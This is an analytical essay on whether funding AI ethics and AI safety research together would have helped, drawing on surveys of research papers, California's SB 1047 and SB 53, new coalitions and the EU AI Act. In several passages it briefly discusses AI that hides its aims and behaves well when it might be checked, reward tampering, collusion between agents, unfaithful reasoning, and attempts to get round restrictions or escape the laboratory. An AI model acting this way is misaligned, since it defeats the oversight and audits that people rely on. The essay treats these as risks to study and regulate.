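How much the hypothesis helps the case for joint funding depends on how much of the danger is gradual. Let *g* be the share of catastrophic risk that builds up gradually. If ethics funding cuts the gradual risk by a fraction *u* and the sudden risk by a fraction *v*, it cuts the total by *gu* + (1 − *g*)*v*. If a fifth of the risk is gradual, and the funding cuts that part by 10 per cent and the rest not at all, the total falls by 2 per cent. A 2.5 per cent cut in the sudden risk alone would reduce the total by the same amount.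 Someone who thinks that most of the danger is sudden should therefore care less about Kasirzadeh's scenario than about whether any ethics research also applies to an AI that turns on its makers or helps a murderer.

### Where the resemblance fails

Investigators could check the defendant-scoring software against records, and the program didn't behave differently when it was being examined. They would lose both advantages with an AI that hid its aims. It would behave well whenever it might face a check, so a clean record would prove little. Audits by ethics researchers guard against a company that knows about a fault and keeps quiet. The company that made this AI might not know about its aims either, and opening the company's files might reveal nothing.

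Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found some concerns almost only in safety papers, including tampering with reward signals, collusion between AI agents, and models whose written reasoning doesn't reflect how they reach their answers. Safety researchers can work on the last of these in existing models, and they have begun to monitor models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. The danger therefore has a present-day counterpart of sorts, but the people working on it already belong to the safety field, and it is hard to see what a grant for research on lending or policing would have added.

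The pathogen case is different because the AI can cause harm without malfunctioning, by giving a competent answer to someone who plans to kill people. Ethics researchers study similar problems, such as deepfakes that impersonate people and the tricks users rely on to get round a model's restrictions. Some of what they learn about blocking determined users should apply to the pathogen case too.

Safeguards against catastrophic misuse can tolerate less error than safeguards against present harms. A filter that stops 99 of every 100 abusive images does a great deal of good, but letting through even one in 100 requests for help with a pathogen may be a complete failure. The safeguards also require different expertise. Judging whether an answer would help a poisoner takes biologists and chemists, and the social scientists and lawyers whom an ethics programme would have hired can't do it.

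Many remedies for present harms take effect after the harm has occurred. Someone documents it, a court or newspaper takes it up, and the company changes the software. This is a reasonable way to deal with a fault that hurts a few people at a time, but it cannot protect the victims if the first serious failure kills millions.

Safety engineering offers a partial way around this. At the Stanford meeting, Shalaleh Rismani of Mila, a research institute in Montreal, proposed a method that starts with the losses people want to avoid and works back to the controls whose failure could cause them. Valenzuela and Harding note that the method assumes people know which losses they care about and have some control over the system. A bank can assume both about its lending software, but people might not have that control over a deceptive and very capable AI.

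### What researchers in the two fields write about

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh measured how much attention AI ethics and AI safety researchers give to each other's field and, separately, which problems each group works on. Their sample of 3,555 papers includes all 1,775 from the two main AI ethics conferences since 2018. AI safety has no such conference, so they gathered the other 1,780 from an earlier collection and from work by 35 laboratories and individual researchers.

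The language model scored each paper from 1 to 4 on how seriously it discusses the other field's positions and on how far it brings the concerns of both fields together. The 95.4 per cent of papers in the "disengagement" group scored low on both. Of the remaining 163, 72 combined concerns from both fields without really discussing the other side's views, 59 did both, and 32 discussed the other side mainly to reject it.

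The marks are rough. The two researchers graded 272 papers, and their agreement with the model, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was at first 0.48 for discussion and 0.38 for combination. It rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's reasons and revised some of their own marks, but that second comparison favours the model. They also rechecked only 100 of the more than 3,300 papers in the big group, so they may have missed some that belong elsewhere. The general result is still easy to believe, because 75 per cent of the ethics papers and 60 per cent of the safety papers never mention the other field.

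Co-authorship shows a similar separation. Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1 per cent of collaborations stay within one field, and they calculate that this would rise to 90.7 per cent without the 400 best-connected authors. A donor could have supported many of these authors quite cheaply, but in 2015 it would have had to guess who they would be.

To find out whether AI ethics and AI safety researchers work on the same problems, even if they ignore each other, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh labelled papers from both fields by the risks and remedies in their titles and abstracts. One of the two did all the labelling, and no one checked it independently. Researchers in both fields worry that AI systems are too opaque, that researchers can't reproduce results or trust benchmarks, and that governance is too weak. But they do different work under these shared headings. On governance, ethics researchers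 mostly want to know who is accountable and who must pay, while safety researchers want systems to be technically reliable from design to retirement. On opacity, ethics researchers ask whether a person can understand and use the explanation for a decision, while safety researchers ask what is going on inside the network.

The few papers that cross between the fields are mostly about values and rules. About a fifth of the disengaged papers deal with robustness, which means keeping a system working when someone tries to break it, but none of the 59 papers that combine both fields and discuss the other side's views deals with it. This supports the political and legal arguments for joint funding more than the hope that ethics research would have improved the engineering. Testing may be an exception, since both fields doubt that benchmarks measure what they are supposed to.

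Some safety researchers now want more of this common work. *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* (Curtis, Iyer and colleagues, 2025), co-authored by Victoria Krakovna of the Future of Life Institute, finds significant overlap in the outcomes that people with different views want from AI. But almost everyone wants AI to turn out well, so some overlap is to be expected.

Agreement on remedies is harder. In November 2023 Kamala Harris, then the American vice-president, said that governments must address threats to humanity as a whole as well as threats to individuals and communities. Many people applauded, but Brian Chen, policy director at Data & Society, objected in *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”* (2023) that the speech still built policy around "safe AI". His complaint suggests that adding present harms to a list of dangers would not by itself have won over the ethics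 side.

### Five remedies

Bias correction means changing the data, the model or the decision threshold so that a system doesn't make worse errors about one group than another. A system with fair error rates can still pursue the wrong goal or explain how to grow a pathogen.

The two aims can even conflict. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite work showing that some methods for reducing toxic language make a model's predictions worse for marginalised groups. They also found that authors who engage with the other field mention discrimination as a risk more often than other authors, but work less often on ways to correct it. The samples are small, and the differences could be due to chance. Safety techniques sometimes help with bias. The AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a language model. According to Valenzuela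 and Harding, the model trained on those principles was slightly less biased than one trained on the company's own, and performed equally well. But the case for joint funding needs ethics research to benefit safety, and this example shows the reverse.

**Liability** is mostly a remedy for present harms. A company that has to compensate the people its software injures has a reason to be careful, provided that the victims can show what happened and the company can pay. Either condition could fail in a catastrophe, and a court can't award damages after an extinction. If a company worth $500 billion runs a one-in-a-thousand risk of an accident that would cost the world $50 trillion, the expected harm is $50 billion. But the company can't lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is $0.5 billion, which gives it about a hundredth of the incentive it should have. Liability for smaller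 accidents could still encourage habits that help to prevent large ones, and legislators could require insurance.

Interpretability, or working out how a system reaches its outputs, could help with both present harms and catastrophic risks, but AI ethics and AI safety researchers do different versions of it. A person who has been refused a loan wants to know what to change, and an answer such as "a higher income would have been enough" may do. That answer describes how the system responds to different applicants, so it would not expose an AI that behaves well in order to deceive. To detect that kind of deception, safety researchers try to trace the calculations inside the network.

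AI ethics and catastrophic-risk research share some tools. Both use autoencoders, networks that compress information and reconstruct it. Ethics researchers use them to find bias in what a model has learned, and catastrophic-risk researchers use them to find the concepts a model uses. Kasirzadeh takes the move from interpretable models to the study of models' inner workings as a sign that methods can pass between the fields. However, catastrophic-risk donors already had their own reasons to fund that study, so an ethics grant would probably have added little to it.

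Outside audits help with both present harms and catastrophic risks, because much of what makes an audit work doesn't depend on the particular danger. An auditor of lending software or of a pathogen test needs a legal right to see the system and the company's records, protection from retaliation if the company dislikes the findings, and a reporting standard that the company didn't write. Ethics researchers have developed much of the practice, including standard documents that describe where a dataset came from and what a model is for.

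Audits for present harms and catastrophic risks differ in what they look for and when. An auditor can often check lending software for unfairness once it is in use, but a check for catastrophic abilities has to come before release, and perhaps during training. If auditors' right of access began when a product went on sale, it would be enough for lending software but too late for a system that can escape from the laboratory.

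**Incident reporting** also helps with both present harms and catastrophic risks, if the rules are broad enough. Companies, users or officials report what went wrong to a body that looks for patterns. This suits present harms well because they recur. Kasirzadeh wants something similar for gradual catastrophe, with regulators in different sectors sharing data and noticing when separate disruptions begin to reinforce each other. For a sudden catastrophe, the useful reports are of near misses, such as an AI that tried to get round its restrictions inside a laboratory or a user who almost obtained instructions for a weapon. A scheme that records only injuries to the public would miss these near misses.

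A donor who wanted friendly grantees might have found it awkward to recruit ethics researchers to work on these two remedies. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that public oversight, which includes auditing and incident reporting, came up in only one of the 21 ethics papers that look for common ground with safety, but in seven of the 26 that attack the safety field. The numbers are small, but they suggest that some of the people best placed to design a remedy for both kinds of harm were among the donors' harshest critics.

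## Would joint funding have built a stronger political coalition?

Joint funding might have turned some of the safety field's critics into allies, so that lawmakers heard one large group asking for controls on AI instead of two small groups arguing with each other. Several roughly similar alliances have formed since 2024 without joint funding, and they are the best evidence of how much it could have added.

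### How a grant might produce an ally

If Open Philanthropy had paid in 2017 for a small institute to audit the software that courts and employers use, some of the institute's staff would later have moved to safety organisations, and a few safety researchers might have spent a year there. Each field would then have had people who could explain it to the other. The institute's director would have met the donor's other grantees and learned which of them kept their word. In March 2023, the people drafting the letter that called for a pause in AI training could have phoned her to find out how researchers who study present harms would react.

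A coalition also needs shared demands. Arnold and Toner (2024), in *AI Regulation's Champions Can Seize Common Ground*, proposed that the two camps campaign together for more government staff who understand AI, better ways of measuring what AI systems can do, outside auditors, a public system for tracking incidents, disclosure rules and clear liability. They suggested that federal agencies could require an outside auditor's certificate for at least some of the AI systems they buy, and that a public body could supervise the auditors, as one already does for the firms that audit American public companies. Both worked at CSET, the think tank that Open Philanthropy had funded heavily, so the donor's own grantees were already arguing for a coalition.

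Arnold and Toner blamed the feud for the lack of a united front in Washington, where most of the dozens of AI bills before Congress had stalled. But the two camps would have been weak even together. *The "ethics vs safety" fight misses the real enemy*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, reports that Meta alone had thirty lobbyists working on AI, and that two thirds of the meetings members of the European Parliament held about AI in 2023 were with companies and trade associations. The article, whose author belongs to the safety community, adds that both camps supported the EU's AI Act and the 2023 American executive order on AI. They backed the same policies despite their hostility, and no donor had to reconcile them first.

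Legislators also care how many of their own voters support a policy. A research institute has almost no members, but unions, churches and parents' groups have them in nearly every district. Grants for AI ethics research would have helped those groups only indirectly, by giving them findings to campaign with. A donor who wanted to mobilise voters would have had to pay organisers, and Open Philanthropy would probably have refused to fund campaigns for rules on smaller harms.

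### Agreeing on a law without agreeing on the reasons

Allies may not need to settle their differences if they can reach what Stix and Maas, following the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, call an "incompletely theorized agreement". The drafters of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, for example, agreed on a list of rights without agreeing on where rights come from. Stix and Maas recommend such agreements when the underlying disagreement looks impossible to resolve soon and the allies share an urgent practical problem.

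People could support a rule on incident reporting for different reasons. One might want it to catch fraud and another to catch near misses in laboratories, and neither would have to persuade the other. Stix and Maas suggest four areas where this kind of agreement could work: norms for publishing research that others could misuse, limits on military AI, protection against AI-made disinformation, and rules against hidden manipulation and surveillance. Activists and lawyers had already worked on military AI alongside the Future of Life Institute for years.

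The historical cases that Stix and Maas use are weaker parallels than they first appear. The nanotechnology feud came to a head in 2003, when popular coverage of a dispute between Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley turned open questions into a fight between two sides. But Stix and Maas say only that the field "arguably" suffered. The biologists at Asilomar were setting standards for their own experiments, which is easier than getting lawmakers to impose standards on somebody else's company.

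The campaign against anti-ballistic missile systems is the closest parallel of the three. An early plan for international control of atomic weapons failed in 1946. In the 1950s and 1960s, a new group that included social scientists built contacts with Soviet scientists and won over officials in Washington. The treaty limiting anti-ballistic missile systems came 26 years after the failed plan. If alliances between experts mature that slowly, a donor starting in 2015 probably would not have seen results by 2024. The scientists also wanted the same treaty for largely the same reasons, whereas ethics and safety researchers disagreed about what the danger was.

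Stix and Maas acknowledge weaknesses in such agreements. Partners who never discuss their reasons can't tell where the agreement will break, and it may break as soon as the technology changes. By acting quickly on one policy, they may also cut short a discussion that would have led them to a better one. The worst outcome is an agreement on a phrase like "responsible AI development", which stops people from discussing their differences and produces no rule.

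The device also weakens the case for joint funding. It is meant for people who disagree, so the better it works, the less they need a donor to build good relations between them. Money could still have paid for lawyers to draft the clauses and for months of meetings where each side learned what the other could accept, but that is a much smaller role than building a movement.

### California's SB 1047

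In 2024 the California state senator Scott Wiener put forward SB 1047, a bill aimed at preventing catastrophes. *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), from the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes the June version, which covered AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and over $100 million of computing. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to write a safety plan and be able to shut the model down. Before releasing it, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon, or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. Outside audits would have become compulsory in 2028, and developers would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident. Audits and incident reporting are the two remedies most useful against both present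 harms and catastrophic risks, but the bill would have applied them only to catastrophic risks.

The coalition behind SB 1047 was still broad. Its three co-sponsors were the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit concerned with extinction; Economic Security California Action, an economic justice group; and Encode Justice, a youth organisation. *SB 1047 was vetoed but public commentary now can assist*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reproduces the sponsors' list of supporters. The list includes the service workers' union SEIU, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Iron Workers, the National Organization for Women, the Latino Community Foundation, more than 70 academics and more than 120 employees of leading AI companies. It doesn't name any centre for AI ethics research.

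Some of these supporters agreed on one policy for different reasons. Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm told KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster, that people could back the bill without finding it plausible that an AI would wake up and kill everyone. Others seem to have joined through bargaining. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, a blog post sympathetic to the safety groups, says somebody struck a deal that merged another group's wish list with theirs. The result was probably CalCompute, a publicly owned computing cluster for researchers and start-ups, which has little to do with preventing mass casualties. Groups can make deals like that without liking each other or having shared a donor.

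The opposition included Meta, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, the California Chamber of Commerce and several leading AI researchers, among them Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun. Fortune (2024) reports that critics found the bill's language too vague. The Chamber of Commerce also objected that developers had to certify a model as harmless before training it, a requirement that the committee then removed. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) reports that Meta, Microsoft and Google wrote little about the bill's whistleblower protections in their letters to lawmakers and concentrated on its testing and safety rules. The whistleblower protections, which any trade unionist could defend, were apparently the hardest part of the bill to attack.

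Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. Newsom (2024) objected that it singled out models by cost and computing power, which could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialised models might prove equally or more dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether a system was used in high-risk settings, for critical decisions or with sensitive data, which an ethics researcher might have raised too. On its face, the veto supports the case for joint funding, because a bill drafted with people who study lending or policing software would have dealt with how systems are used.

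The veto is weaker evidence than it looks. Newsom's message opens by praising California as home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and he was under pressure from prominent Democrats as well as from the industry. Tech.co's *AI Workers Rebel Against Employers to Back Safety Bill* lists Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, and London Breed, the mayor of San Francisco, among the opponents. His stated reason for the veto may therefore not have been the real one. Rules on use would also have created new opponents, since banks, employers and hospitals had no particular reason to fight a bill about models that cost $100 million to train.

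SB 1047 did not need more allies in the state Senate, which passed an earlier version by 32 votes to 1, 11 votes more than a majority. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill after signing more than a dozen others on "specific, known risks" from AI in the previous 30 days. He was evidently willing to regulate present harms while refusing a law on catastrophe. Joint funding would probably have affected the bill's text more than whether it became law.

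### Allies who came anyway

Encode Justice, now called Encode, began by working on present harms. Sneha Revanur founded it in 2020, as a teenager, to oppose a Californian ballot measure that would have replaced cash bail with software that scores defendants, the same sort of software that Angwin had investigated. Four years later the group co-sponsored SB 1047, which was defeated. The alliance survived, and in 2025 Encode and Economic Security California Action sponsored the bill's successor, SB 53, with a new partner, the Secure AI Project. SB 53 became law. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes its supporters as a large coalition of civil society, labour and AI safety groups, plus Anthropic.

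People who begin with algorithmic bias can come to campaign on catastrophic AI risk, as Encode's members did. But these young activists had no academic school of thought to defend, so they could change their agenda more easily than a professor who had spent ten years criticising the safety field. A donor in 2020 would have found few such groups and could not have known which would take up catastrophic risk.

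The widest agreement so far came in July 2025, when the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Senators could vote that way out of concern about deepfakes, children, states' rights or loss of control over AI, without agreeing on what states should do with the powers they kept. The vote was an almost pure example of an incompletely theorized agreement. The margin is weak evidence of any coalition's strength, though, because no single group can have been decisive in a vote of 99 to 1, and senators often join the winning side once the result is clear. The vote also only blocked a measure, which is much easier than passing one.

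*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) is more ambitious. It calls for keeping humans in charge of AI, and its website displays the logos of about 40 organisations. They include the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, America's main union federation, as well as the American Federation of Teachers, the Congress of Christian Leaders, the conservative Institute for Family Studies and Progressive Democrats of America. The site also shows the logos of the Future of Life Institute, ControlAI and Pause AI, which campaign about catastrophic risk. A few of the organisations work on ethics or digital rights, but the site does not list Data & Society, the research institute whose policy director had objected to building policy around "safe AI".

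The Pro-Human AI Coalition, which followed, has more than 50 member organisations and plans joint work on state, federal and international policy, campaign messages, and the design of AI systems. Omidyar, a regular funder of AI ethics, sits on its steering committee with the Future of Life Institute. Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the institute, also co-founded the coalition. So in 2026 a funder of work on present harms and a leading campaigner on catastrophic risk were helping to run the same coalition, though no earlier programme of joint funding had brought them together.

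These alliances weaken the claim that lack of money was what held a coalition back. Part of the coalition that joint funding would have produced has formed without it, so the gain from funding is only what it would have added beyond that. The arrival of powerful products, a common opponent and some alarming events probably brought the members together, and no grant in 2015 could have supplied any of those. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, credit this year's incidents of AI systems going rogue, and the backlash to them, with much of the change in American politics.

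Joint funding might have produced in 2021 the sort of coalition that formed in 2024. The three extra years would have mattered only if the coalition could have won a law during them. The most likely time was 2023, when lawmakers had suddenly become interested in AI after ChatGPT and the companies, in Arnold and Toner's account, may have been caught off guard. Senator Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, held a series of forums on AI that year, but they ended in few concrete recommendations beyond more public investment. A coalition with an agreed bill might have achieved more, but Congress passes few laws of any kind and would have had to pass this one against the industry's objections.

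Joint funding might also have brought in the academic critics, who have joined campaigners against catastrophic AI risk less readily than unions, churches and family groups have. A donor could have gained something by courting these academics early if they matter because they know how to write audit rules, but a teachers' union is probably a more useful ally if they matter mainly as voices in the press.

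### Do the two causes compete for attention?

Those critics keep their distance partly because they believe talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. If the public and politicians have only a fixed amount of attention to give, a coalition would have had to divide it, and each partner would have lost something by joining.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sets out this argument in two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk has four effects: it brings hype and investment to AI, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation, allows companies to steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for systems that don't exist yet. The second is that if it has these effects, it distracts from present harms. The conclusion that it distracts from present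 harms follows from these premises, so the question is whether they are true.

Swoboda and colleagues doubt nearly all of these claims. Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they think the success of ChatGPT explains this more simply than fear of extinction does. Executives have long dominated policy debates about their own industries, including tobacco and energy, usually by playing down risks. Swoboda and colleagues also note that Governor Newsom signed laws against deepfakes and vetoed the bill on catastrophic AI risk. They concede that some trade-offs are real. Someone worried about bias may want developers to clean up training data, for instance, while someone worried about extinction may think that does nothing to reduce the risk of extinction.

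Their conclusion that there is little evidence of distraction seems fair, although Risto Uuk, one of the group, works for the Future of Life Institute and so has a side in the dispute. But the Newsom example should worry a donor who fears catastrophe. It shows that politicians who talk about extinction don't neglect present harms, but also that they can deal with those harms and leave extinction for later.

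*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online survey experiments that tested the distraction argument on 10,800 people. The samples were 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June. Participants read five headlines, with the opening lines of the stories, about AI as a threat to humanity, its present harms, or its benefits, while a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that only the content differed. Depending on the study, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were in the next ten years, and how large their impact would be.

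The headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 on a five-point scale in February and by 0.25 in June. They also raised ratings of its capacity to cause present harms, by 0.18 in February and 0.12 in June, though the 0.12 rise could be due to chance after correcting for the number of tests.

One result from May suggested the opposite. People who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. But Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests, about three would look significant at the 5 per cent level even if the headlines had no effect. After they corrected for this, the P-value was 0.051, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. In June, they asked each person to rate every statement instead of one chosen at random from each category. This time, people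 who had read about extinction rated the impact 0.11 points higher, a difference indistinguishable from zero. The range calculated from the published P-value runs from a fall of about 0.2 to a rise of about 0.4. That rules out a fall as large as the one in May, at least among Americans, since the June study had no British participants.

So reading about extinction doesn't seem to make people care less about bias or job losses. However, the experiments measured opinions shortly after people read a few headlines, and people can rate every danger highly without having to choose between them. Committee time and grant money are limited, and no one has tested this on a legislature. Hoes and Gilardi remove one reason for refusing a coalition, but they don't show that a coalition would have won anything.

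Donors who fear catastrophe have the opposite worry, that attention will go to present harms and stay there. Participants in all the June groups rated existential risks well below present harms, both for AI's capacity to cause them and for their likelihood. According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, a poll by the Seismic Foundation put existential risk last among the public's concerns about AI in every demographic group, so a coalition that chose its demands by popularity would put preventing extinction last.

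### What a coalition might have cost

Anton Leicht, a commentator quoted by Transformer, worries that a popular movement that tries to address everyone's complaints about AI will drop existential risk, because the demands that draw popular support, such as a ban on new data centres, don't necessarily make good policy. Supporters of a broad movement reply that extinction may never get political attention without help from more popular causes. Alex McCoy, who recruits left-wing allies for the advocacy group Humans First, told Transformer that Congress will legislate on AI one way or another and that the groups that take part will shape the result. Both sides may be right, because a coalition can win a hearing for its least popular demand and still trade that demand away first.

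Groups can miss this kind of trade until it is too late because they mean different things by "safety". In *Contesting AI Safety*, Wang (2024) compares SB 1047 with the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. In the blueprint, a safe system is one that independent auditors have checked and that doesn't discriminate. Under SB 1047, it was one that wouldn't kill large numbers of people. A system could meet either definition and fail the other. Wang calls safety a "boundary object", a concept loose enough for groups to cooperate on while each means something different by it. For example, people who worry about extinction and people who want to beat China can agree on controls over advanced chips, yet the resulting tension between the US and China may increase the danger of catastrophe as much as reduce it.

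The remedy is to agree on clauses and thresholds, as Stix and Maas advise. This can be done without losing allies: unions and women's groups supported SB 1047, which included specific dollar thresholds for harm. But the safety side had largely shaped the text those groups supported. If ethics groups had been equal partners from the start, with their own funding, they would have asked for their own clauses, and the bill might have been broader and less strict about catastrophe.

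The partisan drawbacks of joint funding are harder to estimate. Arnold and Toner observe that the labour, racial and environmental harms that ethics researchers stress echo the concerns of the American left, while many people who fear catastrophe are closer to technology libertarians or national security hawks. A coalition across that divide could be unusually persuasive, because politicians notice when opponents agree, but it could also lose people on the right. Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten was most excited by Elon Musk's endorsement of SB 1047, because opponents were presenting the bill as the work of "nanny-state Democrats" and Musk plainly wasn't one. Musk seems unlikely to have endorsed a bill that also required bias audits of hiring software.

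How much it matters if a bill looks left-wing depends on the legislature. It does little harm in California, where Democrats have a wide majority. In the US Senate, most bills need 60 votes and a party rarely has that many seats, so a bill usually fails if one party sees it as belonging to the other. The alliance would therefore have been a greater risk for a donor seeking a federal law than for one seeking a California law.

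However, the safety side has had allies on the right as well as the left. The Institute for Family Studies and Progressive Democrats of America both endorsed the Pro-Human AI Declaration. Hashim and Irwin mention that Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, co-sponsors an AI Kill Switch Act, while Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic nominee for senator in Michigan, wants to ban superintelligent AI. They also report that partisan moves hurt Leading the Future, a political fund that arrived with more than $100 million from the AI industry and its investors to discourage regulation. The fund courted donors from both parties, then alienated some of them, and it took in no new donations last quarter. Public opinion may now be strong enough for both parties to want regulation without a coalition to broker it, but that was not so in 2017, when a donor would have had to choose its political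 allies.

The donor's name is another liability, which is why Coefficient Giving calls policy money "less fungible" than other grants. Many catastrophic-risk donors have close links to effective altruism (EA), the movement to do the most good with one's money and time. During the fight over SB 1047, Garry Tan, the head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, responded to a list of the bill's EA-linked supporters with "EA just doing EA things", Fortune reports. Jaan Tallinn had funded some of the organisations on the list. EA is also unpopular on the left. A former Biden official quoted by Transformer said that left-wingers in Washington "think EAs are the devil".

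If those donors had also funded unions, civil rights groups and ethics institutes, Tan could have applied his remark to the entire list. SEIU and the National Organization for Women were useful allies partly because nobody could plausibly accuse them of backing the bill for a billionaire's money. Joint funding might have enlarged the coalition but made its members look as though they all spoke for one donor.

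A donor could have limited the damage by giving openly, keeping its share of each group's income low, and persuading a foundation with a different reputation to give alongside it. Ethics groups could then have shown that they had other supporters and could disagree with the donor without losing most of their income. In the Pro-Human AI Coalition, Omidyar and the Future of Life Institute each appear under their own names, so a union or a church can see that the campaign doesn't belong to either organisation. Donors could have set up something similar years earlier, for far less than the cost of an ethics research programme.

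## Would regulation have come earlier, and would it have covered catastrophic risks?

Ethics and safety researchers would have allied mainly to get laws passed. More money for AI ethics research might have sped up those laws, but they would not necessarily have applied to the most capable AI models, the ones that might cause a catastrophe.

Legislators in Europe and the United States have adopted enough AI rules since 2021 to test both claims. The laws that New York City and Colorado passed against biased software did not cover the most capable models. The European Union's AI Act also began as a law about particular uses of AI, but the final version imposes duties on the companies that develop the most capable models.

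### How general-purpose models entered the AI Act

The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act sorted AI systems by use. Software that screens job applicants would count as high-risk and face strict duties, including a "conformity assessment", a check before sale that the product meets the law's standards. A spam filter would face almost none. This approach suited the harms that ethics researchers had documented, such as biased decisions about jobs and credit, but not general-purpose models like GPT-3, which one company trains and hundreds of others adapt to different tasks. Such a model has no single use, so it would not have counted as high-risk, and the duties would have fallen on whoever adapted it.

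Uuk (2026) writes in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* that the Future of Life Institute and others warned the Commission about this gap in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. Uuk runs the institute's European policy work and helped to shape the final rules, so he has an interest in showing that the warnings came early. But the institute did publish its position paper on 4 August 2021, and Clarke, Whittlestone and colleagues, who research existential risk, followed six days later with *Submission of Feedback to the European Commission’s Proposal for a Regulation* (2021).

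Digital rights groups responded to the same consultation with other priorities. EDRi (2021), a European network of such groups, asked for stronger protection of fundamental rights and more attention to structural, political and economic issues. EPIC (2021), an American privacy organisation, wanted fewer exemptions and more bans. Early pressure to regulate the models seems to have come mainly from AI safety advocates.

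The Council, which represents the member governments, at first took the opposite approach. In November 2021, its Slovenian presidency drafted an article under which selling a general-purpose system would not, by itself, bring the seller under the Act (Open Future, *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope*, 2021). Uuk reasonably calls this draft the earliest hint that the Act's structure had a gap, but the draft would have made that gap permanent.

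Even people who worried about advanced AI disagreed about exempting general-purpose systems. In *How do they define general purpose AI systems?*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter leaned in favour of the exemption because having no regulation seemed better than having badly fitting regulation. A second said the exemption would let companies avoid checks on the systems that most needed them. The second commenter also noticed that a separate article would let lawmakers impose duties on general-purpose systems later without burdening every other product, which is roughly what happened.

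France, which held the presidency next, proposed duties for the developers of these systems in 2022. The software industry group BSA was already objecting in September, before ChatGPT appeared at the end of November. It said the proposal would regulate a whole technology instead of risky uses, and would create "virtually impossible" obligations. The position the Council agreed around the time of ChatGPT's release included duties for developers, but a developer could escape them by ruling out all high-risk uses in its instructions.

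In June 2023 the European Parliament proposed a separate set of rules for "foundation models", its term for general-purpose models. According to a comparison the Council of the EU prepared for the final talks, Parliament and the Council both wanted to share responsibility more fairly among the companies along the supply chain. That November the French and German governments opposed regulating such models at all. Shrishak (2023), a researcher at the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, replied that leaving them unregulated would help American companies dominate the European market. Agence Europe reported in December that France, Germany and Italy had pressed for codes of conduct instead of these rules, and that Parliament's approach "seems to have prevailed".

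This history counts against the view that earlier regulation would have been better. If the EU had finished the Act in the first half of 2022, it would probably have adopted something like the Slovenian exemption. It might have amended the Act after ChatGPT came out, but amending a law is slower than changing a draft, and companies that had built their businesses on the exemption would have defended it.

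### What each side asked for

The Future of Life Institute's brief *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (May 2022) reads much like the work of an ethics group and never mentions extinction. Its examples are a model that spread extremist content, one that showed bias against Muslims, one that revealed personal data, and a chatbot that told someone to commit suicide. It also argues that small European firms would carry the whole burden of making American models comply. That argument may have mattered more to national governments than bias or catastrophe. The institute wanted developers to assess foreseeable misuse, register their systems and pass an outside assessment before selling them.

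Later that month, Shrishak and Uuk (2022) published *The EU AI law will not be future-proof* in Euractiv, a news site on EU affairs. The article opened with a language model that Meta admitted was prone to toxic language and stereotypes. They asked the EU to assign responsibility explicitly to developers, according to Open Future's *Future of Life Institute’s op-ed on GPAI* (2022). A safety organisation and a civil liberties organisation were thus working on the same clause six months before ChatGPT was released.

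Leading ethics researchers made their main intervention in April 2023, when Gebru, Hanna, Kak and colleagues published *Five considerations to guide the regulation of “General Purpose AI”*. They argued that some harms are built into a model through its data and design, so the companies that adapt it can't remove them. They wanted the law to cover data collection, training and testing as well as use, and to stop developers from escaping responsibility with a disclaimer. More than 50 people and organisations signed the paper, according to AI Now Institute's *GPAI is high risk, should not be excluded from EU AI Act*.

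The argument Gebru and colleagues make about design also applies, almost unchanged, to catastrophic risks. If a model can explain how to make a pathogen, a company that uses it to answer customers' emails can't remove that ability, so the law has to apply to the developer.

The two sides disagreed about what the rules should cover. Gebru and colleagues wanted a broad category that included ordinary statistical models for predicting health risks or allocating welfare. They also warned against writing particular benchmarks into law, because researchers had not agreed on how to test these systems. RCG, a group concerned with global catastrophic risks, wanted a narrow "frontier" tier, defined at first by the computing power used in training, and an independent AI Office to set the thresholds. The Future of Life Institute (2023) wanted the rules to cover systems that act or plan over longer periods.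 In *An EU AI Act that works for people and society* (2023), the Ada Lovelace Institute asked for vetted outside researchers to have a right to inspect models and attack them to find weaknesses, which both sides could use.

The ethics researchers probably deserve little credit for getting general-purpose models into the Act. Gebru and colleagues wrote that the Council had already accepted some duties for developers and that Parliament was reportedly considering more. Their brief may still have helped close the disclaimer loophole, since it came out two months before Parliament settled its position.

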